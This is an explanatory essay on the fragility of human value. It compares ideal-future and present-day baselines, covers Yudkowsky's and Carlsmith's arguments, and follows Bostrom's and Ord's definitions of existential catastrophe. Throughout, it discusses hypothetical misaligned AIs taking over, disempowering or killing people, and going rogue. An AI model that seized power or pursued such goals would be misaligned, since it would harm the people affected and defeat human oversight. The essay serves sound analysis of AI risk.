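# Lost future value and harm to living people in arguments that human value is fragile

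## Two baselines for judging a future shaped by AI

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. One of the field's older arguments starts from the claim that people care about many different things, including health, friendship, novelty, knowledge and freedom. It concludes that if a very powerful AI reshaped the world to fit a list of values that was nearly right but lacked one or two items, the future would contain almost none of the value it could have had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, made this argument in the essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). The conclusion is now called value fragility, the claim that a future intensely optimised for slightly different values is worth little by the original values.

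Saying that a future would have "almost none of the value it could have had" compares it with the best available future, while saying that "everyone dies" compares it with the lives people have now. A future might be dreadful compared with the best available one and still be fairly good compared with the present. AI might kill everyone, but inferring this from the fragility of value requires further steps.

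### Misaligned goals and lost control

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers intended. Incompetence alone does not make an AI misaligned. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a system designed to make money on the stock market. If the system loses money because it misjudges a share price, it has made a mistake but was still pursuing the goal its designers intended. A misaligned system competently pursues a goal they did not intend. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who steals from the company, as opposed to one who gives a bad presentation. Misalignment can hurt people badly without threatening humanity's whole future. In another of Carlsmith's examples, an AI in charge of an electrical grid sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms.

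Some writers use "misaligned" more narrowly. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses "prepotent" AI, roughly AI whose effects on the world humanity could not stop, and reserves "misaligned" for prepotent systems that the human species could not survive. The statement that misaligned prepotent AI would wipe out humanity is then true by definition, whereas under the wider usage it is a claim about the world that needs evidence.

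A goal can go wrong by being an incomplete proxy, a stated objective that mentions only some of the things people care about. For example, a hospital might score its doctors on how quickly patients go home, but not on whether they recover. Under light pressure this does little harm, because the doctors just hurry the paperwork. Under heavier pressure they begin to discharge people who are still ill. Extreme optimisation takes this pressure further, pushing the world so hard toward one goal that anything the goal omits is sacrificed whenever that helps achieve it.

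The damage from omitting a good depends on its floor, the lowest level to which that good can fall. For a patient's health, the floor is death, unless something else raises it, such as a rule against sending home anyone with a fever.

An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power without human consent. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, excludes cases in which the AIs acquire their power by trading with people and largely keep their side of the deals. The definition does not require killing, and the *Notes* treat the fraction of people who would die in a takeover as a separate question.

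Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their collective future, whether or not they survive. A takeover would cause this, but it might also happen gradually. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe how institutions could hand over one decision after another until people have no realistic way to take them back. They add that permanently disempowered people could still survive and even prosper materially.

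People in that position would mainly have lost a share in humanity's long-term potential, which is the range of good futures still open to it, including the use of resources beyond Earth. Under the usual definition, an event that destroys this potential is an existential catastrophe, whether or not anyone dies in it.

The potential may be very large. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated it from the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which he took to be about 10¹³. If each star could support 10¹⁰ biological humans, the supercluster could house 10²³ people at once. If people could also live as simulated minds on computers powered by the stars, his estimate rises to about 10³⁸ lives per century.

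### What each baseline compares

The ideal baseline is the best attainable future, and a future's shortfall is how far it falls below that baseline. The present baseline is how well off living people are today, and a future is judged by whether those people end up better or worse off.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research group Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define a "best feasible future" as one that humanity would reach if things went as well as the 99.99th percentile of how well they could go. They express the value of other futures as a share of that future's value, with near-term extinction as the zero point.

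The two baselines differ in their standard of comparison and in whose welfare counts. The ideal baseline compares a future with the best attainable one and counts everyone who might ever live, while the present baseline compares it with today and counts only people alive now. One of these can change without the other, as when Bostrom considers a utilitarian whose obligations run only to people who exist or will exist. If no living person will last long enough to use the resources of other stars, he reasons, then sudden extinction would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from the lives of the roughly six billion people alive at the time. He calls this a large disaster in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. If some living people might enjoy billions of subjective years among the stars, they stand to lose vastly more.

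But that larger loss is measured against what those people could have had. It does not count as a loss against the present baseline, because nobody has billions of years today.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that each of today's 8 billion people has a life worth 1 unit, for a total of 8 × 10⁹ units, and that the best attainable future is worth 10²⁰ units. A misaligned AI then takes over. It gives every living person a life worth 10 units and uses the rest of the universe for purposes worth nothing to anybody.

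This future is a great success by the present baseline, since every person is ten times better off, but it is close to a total loss by the ideal baseline. Its lives add up to 8 × 10¹⁰ units, while the best future is worth 10²⁰, so it achieves 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the best, or less than one billionth. If the AI had killed everyone instead, the ideal score would have dropped by a negligible amount, from 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to zero.

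The result depends heavily on valuing the best attainable future at 10²⁰ units. That figure is cautious if one adds up lives as Bostrom does, because his supercluster of biological humans, at 1 unit each, would be worth a thousand times more. But it is far too high for someone who gives little weight to people who may never be born. If the best attainable future were worth only 10¹¹ units, the same comfortable world would contain 80 percent of that value, and judging it against either baseline would give nearly the same result.

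The example also leaves out descendants. If 8 billion people lived equally good lives in every century for a billion years, the total would reach 8 × 10¹⁷ units, or 0.8 percent of the best future's total. But the best future should also include its later generations, which would widen the gap again.

Totals can also be misleading on the present baseline. If the AI had killed 4 billion people on its way to power and given the survivors 20 units each, the total would still be 8 × 10¹⁰. Anyone who uses the present baseline has to look at what happens to particular people as well as the total.

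Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define how much better one future is than another. On their definition, a near-best future is more than twice as good as some other future if and only if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other. In the example, the comfortable world is worth 8 × 10¹⁰ units, under a billionth of the value of the best future. A one-in-a-billion chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, has an expected value of 10¹¹ units. The same rule therefore ranks this gamble above a guarantee of the comfortable world, though few of the 8 billion people living there would want someone to take it on their behalf.

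Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss a much milder gamble, with a 60 percent chance of a near-best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction. They grant that it is not intuitively obvious that people should prefer this gamble to being guaranteed any one of many futures that seem wonderful, but they ultimately defend the view that implies people should.

### Four outcomes

Powerful AI might leave people thriving and in charge of what happens beyond Earth. It might leave them comfortable but without power, as in the example. Or everyone might die, in which case the loss against the ideal baseline depends on whether the remaining AI systems build something valuable. The table uses the example's numbers and also assumes that living people get 10 units each if they survive and nothing if they die, and that the valuable AI civilisation is worth half as much as the best attainable future.

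| Outcome | Each living person (today: 1 unit) | Whole future (best: 10²⁰ units) | Present baseline | Ideal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People thrive and shape the cosmos | 10 | 10²⁰ | Ten times better than today | No shortfall |
| People live comfortably without power | 10 | 8 × 10¹⁰ | Ten times better than today | Shortfall of more than 99.9999999% |
| People die and a valuable AI civilisation follows | 0 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | Everyone loses everything | Shortfall of 50% |
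| People die and nothing of value follows | 0 | 0 | Everyone loses everything | Shortfall of 100% |

Thriving ranks highest and the empty future lowest on both baselines. On the present baseline, comfort without power ties with the best outcome and the AI civilisation ties with the worst, but on the ideal baseline the AI civilisation is far better than human comfort. This ranking doesn't depend on the stipulated 50 percent, since an AI civilisation would need only a little more than one part in 1.25 billion of the best attainable value to rank above human comfort.

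Writers on the long-term future discuss the possibility that people will live comfortably without power, though their terms can obscure it. In *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill (2025) writes that a future could be "truly wonderful, compared to the current world" and still fall radically short of what is possible. He also divides the task of improving the future into "Surviving" and "Flourishing", and he counts permanent disempowerment, like extinction, as a failure of Surviving, which means that people could live long and pleasant lives under AI rule without having survived in his sense. Redwood Research treats survival separately, arguing that even a takeover that spares humanity would leave people disempowered and would probably make the future much less good.

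A near-zero score can also mislead by making a future seem barren. One contributor to the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against this, arguing that the joy and freedom in a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best attainable value would be real and could far exceed everything good in the world so far.

The case of a valuable AI civilisation is more contentious. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that the replacement of humans by another dominant kind of being need not be a catastrophe if the successors share the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. She adds that even AI without sentience might create many other beings with very good lives. Greaves explicitly makes this judgement from an impartial point of view, and it would not console the people who were replaced.

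Carlsmith lists some grounds for optimism that such a civilisation would arise: intelligent systems might converge on similar goals, or the AIs that displaced humans might be conscious, happy or partly aligned. He rejects one popular reason for expecting convergence, that some goals are "intrinsically right", and finds the other possible reasons harder to assess. *Losing the Future*, a page on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more pessimistic. It puts the chance that a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50 percent, and the chance that it would care about happy conscious experience lower still. The page presents these figures as guesses, with no calculation behind them.

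The same page describes two losses separately. The first is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. The second is that the long-term future is then likely to be empty, with machines harvesting the energy of the stars and nobody happy about it. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

If value fragility is true and a misaligned AI optimises hard for its own goals, two of the four outcomes are ruled out, a thriving humanity in charge of the cosmos and an AI civilisation that is rich by human values. Comfort without power and the empty future both remain possible, and on the ideal baseline they differ by less than one part in a billion. Predicting which of them would happen requires premises about living people: whether killing them would help an AI to gain or keep power, whether its industry would destroy the conditions they need, and whether it would have any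 reason to spare them.

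## The argument that human value is fragile

Yudkowsky wrote *Value is Fragile* near the end of a long series of posts for the blog Overcoming Bias. He says its thesis relies on about 75 percent of those posts, and that summarising them all would take more than a day. So the essay mostly states a conclusion and illustrates it.

The conclusion concerns whatever goals end up shaping the future. Unless those goals inherit human morality in detail, he argues, the future will contain "almost nothing of worth". They must also inherit what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards by which people revise their moral views. He does not set out the argument step by step, but a reconstruction might run as follows:

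1. Human values are numerous and come from the particular history of human evolution, so most possible minds would not share them.
2. Valuable things come into being because an agent that values them acts to produce them.
3. A powerful agent that lacks one of the human values will not acquire it by becoming more intelligent, because it judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has.
4. Some human values matter so much to the rest that a future without one of them would be worth almost nothing, even if it had everything else.
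5. Therefore, if the agents that shape the future lack even one of these crucial values, the future will contain almost nothing of worth.

Yudkowsky defends the claim about intelligence with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even if this AI understood human morality perfectly, it would choose whichever action led to the most paperclips. It would not rewrite its goals to include friendship, because that would lead to fewer. This is his answer to the many people who doubt the claim because they expect a superintelligence to notice that its goal is pointless.

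Yudkowsky also considers the objection that a galaxy of agents quite unlike humans might find great value in their own goals, and that only a bigot would mind. He says he would welcome beings whose pleasures he couldn't empathise with and whose life stories he couldn't understand, but he thinks such a future will come about only if things go right. Wanting many kinds of minds to flourish is itself a human value, which only some humans hold, and a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to act on it.

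### Futures with one value missing

The essay's best-known example is a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom. Yudkowsky imagines it finding one excellent experience and replaying it everywhere it can reach until the end of time.

An intelligent agent doesn't have to get bored eventually. An agent that never tries anything new will miss better options, but this only gives it a reason to explore for a while. A diner who cares only about the quality of the food might try thirty restaurants and then eat at the best one forever. Yudkowsky has described elsewhere how a paperclip maximiser would do the same. It would spend some resources looking for better ways to make paperclips, but as the search brought smaller improvements, it would put more into using the best method it had found. Humans, by contrast, want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, even if natural selection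 first gave them this desire because exploring was useful.

An AI could also value novelty but define it slightly wrongly. Yudkowsky points out that people don't tire of breathing or thinking, though both are repetitive, but they do tire of playing the same level of a video game, even if the pixels change colour a little each time. A civilisation that counted a new shade as a new experience would have its own kind of boredom, but most of what it did would still seem monotonous to humans.

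In another case, the agent has every human value except the value of conscious experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such an agent is possible, because consciousness still confuses him. He also describes the reverse problem, a mind that wants the feelings that go with discovery, love and friendship but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. Such a mind could feel that it has helped a friend who doesn't exist.

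These cases depend on a particular way of combining values. Suppose a future contains ten goods, each with a score between 0 and 1. A future with nine perfect goods and one missing is worth 0.9 if its value is the average of the scores, but 0 if its value is their product. Yudkowsky needs at least some goods to work like factors in a product. Consciousness is a plausible candidate, because a discovery that nobody experiences may have no value. A sense of humour is less plausible, since a future without jokes would be poorer but hardly worthless. He allows for this, claiming only that there is more than one value whose loss would ruin the future, and that the loss of others would not. Elsewhere he has put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of his list.

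Boredom is the more doubtful of his two main examples. Someone who thinks every happy experience adds the same amount of value, however many copies already exist, would think a future that endlessly repeats one happy experience is excellent.

### What the conclusion leaves open

Yudkowsky does not say what happens to the people alive when any of these minds takes control. In the boredom case, the mind might kill them all, or it might leave them the Earth and use the rest of the reachable universe for its one experience. Nearly all the potential future value is lost either way, so the conclusion does not indicate who dies.

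One image in the essay does imply deaths. An optimiser without consciousness turns all the matter it can ever reach, including people, into paperclips. But the people die because the AI uses everything within reach, and the premises about missing values don't establish that it would. For example, an AI could lack boredom and still leave one planet alone.

The essay's strongest wording is also not quite true if people survive. Yudkowsky writes that once the agents in control have lost human values, nothing remains that works to make the universe valuable. But survivors would still have human values, and they could raise children and write songs with whatever resources they had left. To conclude that the future would have no value at all, the argument needs the further premise that people are dead or unable to act on their values. Anyone who cites fragility as a reason to expect human extinction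 would then be assuming what they set out to show.

### Carlsmith's definition

*Value is Fragile* is vague about how much two sets of values must differ and how hard an agent must pursue its own. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, states the claim more exactly, for any two agents. Suppose agents A and B have slightly different values "on reflection", meaning the consistent values each would endorse after some idealised process of thinking them through. Value fragility is the claim that optimising the future very intensely for A's values will, by default, produce a result that is quite low in value according to B's.

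This definition doesn't require A to be a machine or B to be human. An AI that wanted paperclips would value a universe full of flourishing people about as little as people would value one full of paperclips.

Carlsmith separates fragility from the claim that two agents who start with slightly different desires and convictions will end up with at least somewhat different values after reflection. Either claim could be true without the other. Perhaps a wide range of people would converge on the same values if they reflected for long enough, but an agent whose final values differed slightly from theirs would still build a future they found worthless. Or perhaps people would go on disagreeing after any amount of reflection, but each would be happy to live in the future the others wanted.

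If both claims were true, people would have little to look forward to in one another's ideal futures. Carlsmith doubts the claim about reflection, at least for slightly different versions of the same person, because he expects they would often reach the same values. He also says he wouldn't be surprised if the futures that various humans would choose on reflection were pretty great by his own standards.

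A misaligned AI might not reflect at all. If it fills the universe with paperclips, humans gain nothing if it would have preferred staples on reflection. Carlsmith therefore suggests that a better definition might compare two value systems directly and leave out reflection.

### Why intense optimisation matters

The closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has seen is "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. According to the argument, when the options are familiar, outcomes that score highly on a slightly wrong measure of value tend to be valuable. But a stronger optimiser searches a much larger range of options, including many unlike anything people have tried, where the measure no longer tracks true value. The highest-scoring outcome is then, on average,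 no better than a random arrangement of matter, in which most people would see little value.

Average and total utilitarianism, which Carlsmith mentions as an example of similar value systems, can show how this might happen. Both rank outcomes by how well people's lives go, but average utilitarianism uses the average and total utilitarianism uses the total. In a town with a fixed population of 1,000, they recommend the same policies, because whatever raises the average by one point raises the total by 1,000 points.

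Suppose a far more powerful agent can also choose how many people exist. It can create one person with a life worth 100, or a trillion people with lives worth 10 each. An average utilitarian would create the single person, which by the total utilitarian's standards achieves 100 out of a possible 10¹³, or one part in a hundred billion. A total utilitarian would create the trillion people, which by the average utilitarian's standards achieves 10 out of a possible 100. So fragility can be far more severe by one view's standards than by the other's.

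The example only partly supports extremal Goodhart. Even a total utilitarian would prefer one very happy person to a random heap of matter, so the two value systems still partly agree. Carlsmith thinks that neither the Goodhart argument nor examples like Yudkowsky's are enough, in their current form, to show when fragility applies and when it doesn't.

How extreme the optimisation is hardly seems to matter when the AI's goal is to make paperclips. Pursuing either human values or paperclips, even half-heartedly, would produce very little of the other. But paperclips differ from human values far more than slightly, and Carlsmith worries that habitually imagining AIs with such alien goals unfairly favours the argument. He asks readers to imagine an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly odd concept of each. It is much less clear how hard this AI would have to optimise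 before its behaviour differed radically from that of an AI with the right concepts. He concludes that some degree of extremity is important to the argument, but leaves open how much.

The paperclip maximiser example also involves assumptions that are not part of Carlsmith's definition. One is that the AI always wants more resources, since twice the resources give it twice the paperclips. He contrasts this with an AI that could get 99 percent of what it wants from a very small amount of resources and would need the galaxies only for the last 1 percent. Such an AI would have less reason to risk a takeover that might fail. If it did gain control, though, the desire that needs the most resources might eventually determine how it used the galaxies. Modest goals of this sort could therefore make a takeover less likely without much reducing the future value lost if one succeeded.

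The paperclip maximiser also has an unlimited time horizon, so it cares about paperclips in a billion years as much as about paperclips tomorrow. An AI that only wanted to finish this week's tasks would have no use for distant stars. The maximiser cares only about outcomes, whereas a real AI might also follow rules about how to act, such as a rule against deception. Carlsmith notes that fragility arguments apply less neatly to such rules, because those arguments are about an agent that ranks whole histories of the universe.

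More complicated goals would not necessarily help. The digits of pi never settle into a repeating pattern, but a universe full of them would be no better than a universe full of paperclips. An AI might have hundreds of goals and share none of them with humans, or it might share one but neglect it because it gained more by pursuing the others.

If several AIs with different goals each took a share of the universe and optimised it, the result might be paperclips in one region and staples in another. Many people have the intuition that several AIs would do less damage than one. Carlsmith hasn't found a strong argument that a balance of power would prevent such an outcome, though he thinks the intuition deserves more study.

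In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett offers an analogy that is more about how living people would fare. An entirely selfish person has values very different from everyone else's, and everyone else together is billions of times more powerful. Yet under laws and moral norms, that person usually stays alive and has some freedom and a tiny share of the world's resources. Barnett hopes that misaligned AIs would treat humans the same way. His analogy works only if those AIs have something like laws or norms that protect people.

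### Goals that escape the argument

Carlsmith gives some exceptions to fragility. In one, an agent wants at least one paperclip to exist, and another wants as many as possible. If the second agent controls the future, the first gets everything it wants, but if the first is in control, the second may get only one paperclip.

Values that are mainly about preventing something form a larger group of exceptions. Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering would be comparatively content with a universe of paperclips or rocks, because neither contains any pain. Fragility would affect this person only if most ways of optimising the universe produced a lot of suffering. Extremal Goodhart allows for this exception, since a person who doesn't mind a random universe has no reason to fear an outcome that is no better than random. The same person could still be appalled by what an AI did to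 living people while turning the universe into paperclips.

An AI with slightly wrong values might also be nice, in the sense that it gives some weight to how things go by human standards. Carlsmith thinks this could fairly easily make the fragility claim false, especially if people would be satisfied with a modest share of resources. But the weight has to be large enough to affect what the AI does.

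### What fragility adds to the case for AI risk

The orthogonality thesis holds that a superintelligent AI could pursue almost any goal. This isn't alarming by itself, since, as Carlsmith remarks, guns can shoot at many different targets and people can still aim them. If human value is fragile, however, there is reason to worry, because the good targets are so narrow that anything short of excellent aim will miss.

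The fragility of human value gives less reason to think that an AI would seize power. If takeover were extremely easy, an AI might attempt it just to gain the last 1 percent of what it could have, even if it already had the other 99 percent under human control. Even an AI with excellent values might have some reason to take charge. Carlsmith thinks fragility matters more when takeover is difficult, because the AI then has to weigh the risk of failure against what it would get by leaving humans in control. An AI that expects humans to build a future it considers nearly worthless has less to lose by trying.

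### How close is close enough?

Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, questioned in 2019 whether any small error in an AI's values would mean losing everything. She argued that machine learning systems, which learn from examples instead of following a written description, can capture complex things well enough without anybody listing all the details, so perhaps they could capture human values well enough too. She also pointed out that an AI might not take over abruptly. If it became a large part of the world's systems while people could still modify it, the outcome would depend on how strongly its errors pushed the world off course and how quickly people could correct them.

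One reply is that the question of whether value is fragile has no answer until someone specifies the other conditions, including how the AI acts on its goals. Fragility is how much the value of the outcome changes when the goals change slightly and those conditions stay the same. A flawed model of human values might be disastrous in an AI that maximised it without limit, but might do little harm in one that optimised mildly or asked permission before doing anything irreversible. Two people can agree about how flawed the model is and still disagree about fragility because they have different AIs in mind.

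The answer also depends on what counts as a small difference between value systems. Suppose an AI scores every possible future, and each score is within 1 point of that future's true value. However hard the AI optimises, the future it scores highest can be at most 2 points worse than the best one, because it can overrate the former by at most 1 point and underrate the latter by at most 1 point.

Deleting boredom from a long list of human values is also a small change if one counts the items, but it could cause an enormous error in the scores. An endlessly repeated experience could go from scoring almost nothing to scoring the highest of all.

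Success with learned models is weaker evidence against fragility than it first appears. A model might be almost exactly right about every future that resembles its training examples but very wrong about a few strange ones, and a powerful optimiser would probably find those. Someone who says that slightly wrong values would ruin the future also has to explain what "slightly" means, and why the errors in real AI systems would be the kind that ruin it.

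### AI that follows instructions

Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. He is responding to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives. On their account, those AIs would most want a world that humans would consider basically valueless, and superintelligent ones could take over and create it. Carlsmith sees a more general worry behind this argument, that an AI's motivations must be exactly right for it to be safe.

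He accepts much of the argument. He grants that if an AI optimises extremely hard for long-term goals that are not exactly right, it will create a roughly valueless world by human standards, unless its goals also give real weight to something that is exactly right. He also grants that current methods would probably not meet this standard.

Yudkowsky uses "sovereign" for an AI that wants exactly what humans would want on reflection, so that people could safely let it optimise the galaxies even if it accepted no correction. Carlsmith thinks developers should instead aim for AIs that safely follow instructions. In his view, the most important thing is that such an AI reliably rejects opportunities to go rogue, which it can do without sharing anyone's hopes for the distant future. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he again rejects the idea that people need AIs they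 could trust as "dictators-of-the-universe".

Following instructions allows more room for error because the AI only has to behave safely when it actually meets a dangerous opportunity. Carlsmith compares this with software that classifies images. Someone can doctor a picture to fool the software but not a person, and the software may still be reliable enough for practical use.

Carlsmith also gives reasons to think that AIs may turn out less alien than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Current systems learn from a vast amount of human writing early in their training, so they acquire concepts such as honesty before developers try to instil honest behaviour. Natural selection, by contrast, could not make early humans care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. But Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI can understand honesty without being motivated by it.

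An AI that relies on rejecting bad options may still, if it has long-term goals, look for the nearest harmful plan that its scruples don't rule out. Strange motivations would also make its behaviour harder to predict in unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power, and he would want any such period to be short. If their refusals failed and they began to optimise the world for their own long-term goals, the fragility argument would again apply in full.

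### How much misalignment a catastrophe requires

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mainly asks whether AIs would try to gain power, but his argument also bears on how wrong an AI's values would have to be for it to disempower humanity. He gives the example of an AI that places slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea. This AI is misaligned, but he argues that such a small fault gives no reason to expect it to disempower humanity. He suggests that it would need something like "catastrophic underweighting", where it cares far too little about some kinds of human disempowerment, or "rapid swamping", where it values another goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh humanity's loss of control.

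A defender of fragility could reply that small errors can outweigh everything else if they add up. Suppose the AI counts human disempowerment as a loss of 10¹² points and each extra cup of tea as a gain of one thousandth of a point. It would take 10¹⁵ extra cups to offset the loss. If eight billion people each drank ten extra cups a day, they would drink that many in about 34 years.

That calculation assumes that every cup is worth as much as the one before, the kind of assumption Carlsmith finds hidden in the paperclip maximiser. If each cup were worth less to the AI than the last, the total might never reach 10¹² points. Since the AI wants humans to drink the tea, it would also have a reason to keep them alive while it took away their control over the future.

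Thorstad also doubts that AIs will develop goals as crude as those in some well-known examples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours so that it could run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim. Its reply ruled out giving people tumours because the point of a cure is to save lives and reduce suffering. This is decent evidence that language models can work out what people mean by an instruction, but much weaker evidence about what a powerful AI would do, since GPT-4o had no power to use and may have understood the right answer without being motivated to act on it.

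Thorstad also argues against mathematical results about power-seeking, and his argument applies to the idea that good targets are rare. Some of these results come from rearranging the values an agent assigns to different outcomes and counting how many rearrangements lead it to avoid being shut down. Thorstad objects that we can learn little about any particular agent from such counts. A person who could help an old woman across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her, but adding crimes to the list doesn't make a decent person much more likely to commit one.

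Likewise, developers train AIs rather than picking their goals at random, so the fact that bad goals vastly outnumber good ones is less frightening than it would be if the choice were random. This doesn't settle whether training is accurate enough, and it would have to be accurate in the unfamiliar situations that a very powerful AI would create.

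## How existential catastrophe came to be defined as lost potential

Writers on AI risk would use the term "existential catastrophe" for the nearly worthless future that fragility predicts, whatever happened to the people alive at the time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this broad meaning in 2002, and later definitions have kept it.

### Bostrom's first definition

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how severely. A stolen car is a personal risk that its owner can endure, while a fatal crash is personal and "terminal". On a larger scale, a recession is endurable and a genocide is terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal.

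Some terminal outcomes leave their victims alive. Bostrom's examples include permanent severe brain injury, a lifetime prison sentence and permanent enslavement, which put the life a person hoped for out of reach. They also leave people much worse off than before, so they count as severe losses against both the ideal baseline and the present baseline.

The two baselines can give different results under his formal definition, which requires that the bad outcome either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This potential belongs to a line of descent that might last for billions of years, and it can shrink without any living person losing something they have now. For example, people might not notice if their descendants will never leave the solar system.

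Bostrom divided existential risks into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, meaning beings far more capable than people today. In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and permanently loses almost everything people value.

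Everyone alive today could prosper in any of Bostrom's categories of existential catastrophe except a bang. One of his crunches is a world government that permanently holds back progress, and he cites Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* as a well-known example. Most of Huxley's citizens are healthy, comfortable and drugged into contentment. Their world counts as a crunch because it blocks further development, and it would still count if they were happier.

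Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence as both a bang and a shriek. In the bang, a superintelligence given a mathematical problem turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the shriek, it takes over and carries out its faulty goals, wasting most of what the future could have held, but Bostrom did not infer the deaths in the first scenario from this loss.

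Bostrom also considered a version of the definition centred on people now alive, many of whom don't want to die and would like the chance to become posthuman. If a desirable future has to include as many of them as possible, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would be dead by then. He left open whether to define "desirable" this way. Caring only about living people is not enough to make the present the baseline for measuring loss, since under this version an ordinary lifespan is a disaster when the alternative is a much longer one.

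### The four classes

Bostrom (2012) later revised the scheme in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which the journal *Global Policy* published in 2013. He defined an existential risk as one that could either prematurely end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential to develop in desirable ways. He based his new classes of risk on "technological maturity", the stage at which economic productivity and control over nature come close to the highest feasible level.

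| Class | What happens | Could everyone alive today prosper? |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Yes, if it dies out after their lifetimes |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Yes, if progress levels off above today's level |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity but achieves only a small part of the attainable value | Yes, because the part it achieves may include very good lives |
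| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, which later events permanently ruin | Yes, if the ruin comes after their lifetimes |

Stagnation includes what Bostrom calls plateauing, where progress flattens out "perhaps somewhat higher than the present level". A world slightly richer than this one would count as stagnation if it could never improve further.

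A flawed realisation has to be "dismally" flawed, which for Bostrom means that it allows only a small part of the value humanity could otherwise have achieved. One of his examples is a future that has vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks some other crucial ingredient, much like Yudkowsky's future without boredom.

His account of severity is harder to reconcile with these cases. An existential risk must be at least "crushing", meaning it causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life, and he says that all four classes meet this condition. But people on a plateau slightly above today's level have suffered no reduction compared with today. Their situation meets the condition only if "reduction" means a fall from what their lives could have been. Since the word normally means a fall from an earlier level, a reader could easily miss the change of baseline.

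The definition can also exclude the deaths of everyone alive. Bostrom defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. A superintelligent AI would seem to qualify. If AI systems killed every human and went on to build an advanced civilisation, humanity would not, on a literal reading, have gone extinct. Bostrom classes a future in which unconscious machines replace biological minds as flawed realisation, because nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. If the machines were conscious and used the universe well, the killing of eight billion people might not count as an existential catastrophe.

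Bostrom warns that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition. He notes that one might even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

### Ord's version

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, shortened the definition of existential risks to those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would destroy that potential. So would a collapse of civilisation or a failed world, if humanity could never recover from it. He excludes new dark ages, however terrible, unless the damage is permanent.

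Ord describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value", but his concept of existential catastrophe also covers much milder outcomes. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a Convergence Analysis essay that compares the main definitions, quotes him as saying that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds the current state of civilisation, simply locking in the current state would be an existential catastrophe. His example is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. A future in which everyone alive prospers can therefore qualify, provided that their prosperity is stuck far below what humanity could have reached.

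Ord admits that it may seem strange to call something a catastrophe for being far short of optimal. He draws a comparison with parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer immediately, but the long-term results may be catastrophic.

The comparison supports him only in part. The uneducated child grows up worse off than she would have been, whereas many of the people who would have enjoyed humanity's better future may never exist. Her loss also looks catastrophic compared with the ordinary schooling that other children receive. Few people would call it a catastrophe if a child had a good education but not the best one anybody could have devised.

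### From shortfall to catastrophe

With these definitions, someone who accepts fragility can argue as follows:

1. If a misaligned AI gains control of the future and optimises it intensely for its own values, the future will contain only a small part of the value it could have had.
2. Nobody will be able to undo this.
3. A permanent loss of most of humanity's potential is an existential catastrophe.
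4. Therefore, a misaligned AI that gains control and optimises intensely will cause an existential catastrophe.

The argument is valid, and its third step is true by definition, so evidence about AI can only support or weaken the first two. The second is easy to overlook because fragility concerns what an optimised future is worth, not whether the AI will keep its power. People also tend to shorten the conclusion to "misaligned AI is an existential catastrophe", which leaves out the conditions about control and optimisation. Carlsmith's AI that misdirects electricity during storms is misaligned, but it does not affect humanity's long-term potential.

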